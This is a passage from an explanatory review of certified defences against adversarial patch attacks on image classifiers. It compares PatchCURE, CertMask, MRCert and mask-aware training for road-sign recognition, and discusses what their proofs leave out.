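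*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches to reduce this computation. The first part of its network runs once per image and produces features that each depend on only a small region of the image. The defence then masks those features instead of the pixels, so only the rest of the network reruns for each mask. Masking later in the network makes the defence faster but reduces the number of images it can certify. The paper compares PatchCURE with earlier defences on the same processor.

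| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 2% patch | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, fastest of its transformer versions | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, intermediate | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
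| PatchCURE, most robust | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

*PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in its own paper, which used extra training data.*

A defence can now provide a certificate with almost no loss of speed, but raising the certified share from 44% to 61% makes the system about 90 times slower. Several processors can classify the masked images in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

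Better training has improved these defences slightly. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the classifier on the masks that raised its loss the most, rather than on random masks. Xiang's *patch defense leaderboard* lists the result at 82.4% clean accuracy and 64.9% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image.

### Newer results

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent certified accuracy, 75.5%, with 84.5% clean accuracy, against patches covering 2% of the image. It needs only one round of masking, with masks placed so that any possible patch is hidden by six of them. If the predictions for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one.

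This may not be a certificate in the same sense, because the theorems prove that enough masks cover every patch but not that an attacker cannot manipulate the vote. If the classifier were also right on one image where the patch was still visible, the correct label would appear seven times, and the rule would return the most common label, which could be wrong. Minority Reports also uses one round of masking, and it certifies 74.3% of images for detection alone, which is suspiciously close to 75.5%. The speed advantage is also doubtful, because by the paper's own formula the settings for a 2% patch require 1,176 masks, compared with PatchCleanser's 666 combinations.

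Researchers compute certificates on clean test images, but a camera may be looking at a sign that already has a patch on it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that PatchCleanser's test always fails on a patched image that fools the undefended classifier. The test requires the prediction to stay the same under every mask, and the mask that hides the patch changes it. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label for such an image, but it cannot certify that the label is correct.

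MRCert can certify the label of an image that already contains a patch, by checking combinations of up to four masks. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, all of which fooled the undefended classifier. MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 24.8% of the attacked images, and PatchCURE for none. Counting labels without a certificate, PatchCURE was correct on 62.2% and MRCert on 49.0%. On clean images, PatchCURE certified 53.4% and MRCert 39.5%. MRCert took 34 hours on one processor to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

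Without the true label, even this certificate only shows that a patch cannot have changed the prediction. A certified prediction can still be wrong if the model would misclassify the unpatched sign.

### Road signs

Road signs are harder to certify than most photographs because the part that distinguishes one from another is small and central. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinarily trained classifiers, the defence certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs. One of these classifiers got more than half the signs wrong when a mask covered the centre. With that classifier, the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit images, because a 30 looks the same as an 80 when the mask hides the digits.

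They then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. For a ResNet-50, this raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy with the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the new training, because PatchCleanser's designers normally train with random masks and the baseline here was trained without any, so much of the gain may come from using masks at all.

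Under an actual patch attack, the same defended network classified 85.7% of images correctly. The attack targeted the classifier without its defence, so an adaptive attack could reduce accuracy further, but the proof guarantees at least 60.0% accuracy on these images. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 test images, trained each network once and tested only digital patches.

### What the proofs leave out

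Every certificate depends on the patch size the defender assumed. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter of the picture. Shape also matters, as PatchCleanser certified 68.2% of 500 images against a square covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area.

Defending against several patches at once is harder still. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of the same 500 images against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor a leading voting defence could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or more. Eykholt and colleagues fooled their classifiers with several stickers on one sign, so a certificate for a single patch would not have covered their attack.

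Masking defences can give no guarantee against a poster that covers the whole sign, because any mask that hid the poster would also hide the sign. Projected light, shadows and infrared patterns that spread across a sign cause the same problem.

The proofs also apply only if no pixel outside the patch changes. A real sticker may cast a shadow, and a bright one may make the camera adjust its exposure, which changes the whole picture. Assuming a patch larger than the sticker would cover blur around the sticker's edges but would lower certified accuracy, and it would not cover a change in exposure.

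These certificates for road signs assume an image already cropped to the sign. If a patch makes the detector miss the sign, the classifier never receives it. If the patch shifts the crop, the classifier receives a different image from the one in the proof, and the patch may fill a larger share of it. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends certificates to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. This can guarantee that a system reports a stop sign somewhere in the scene, but not that it locates the sign.
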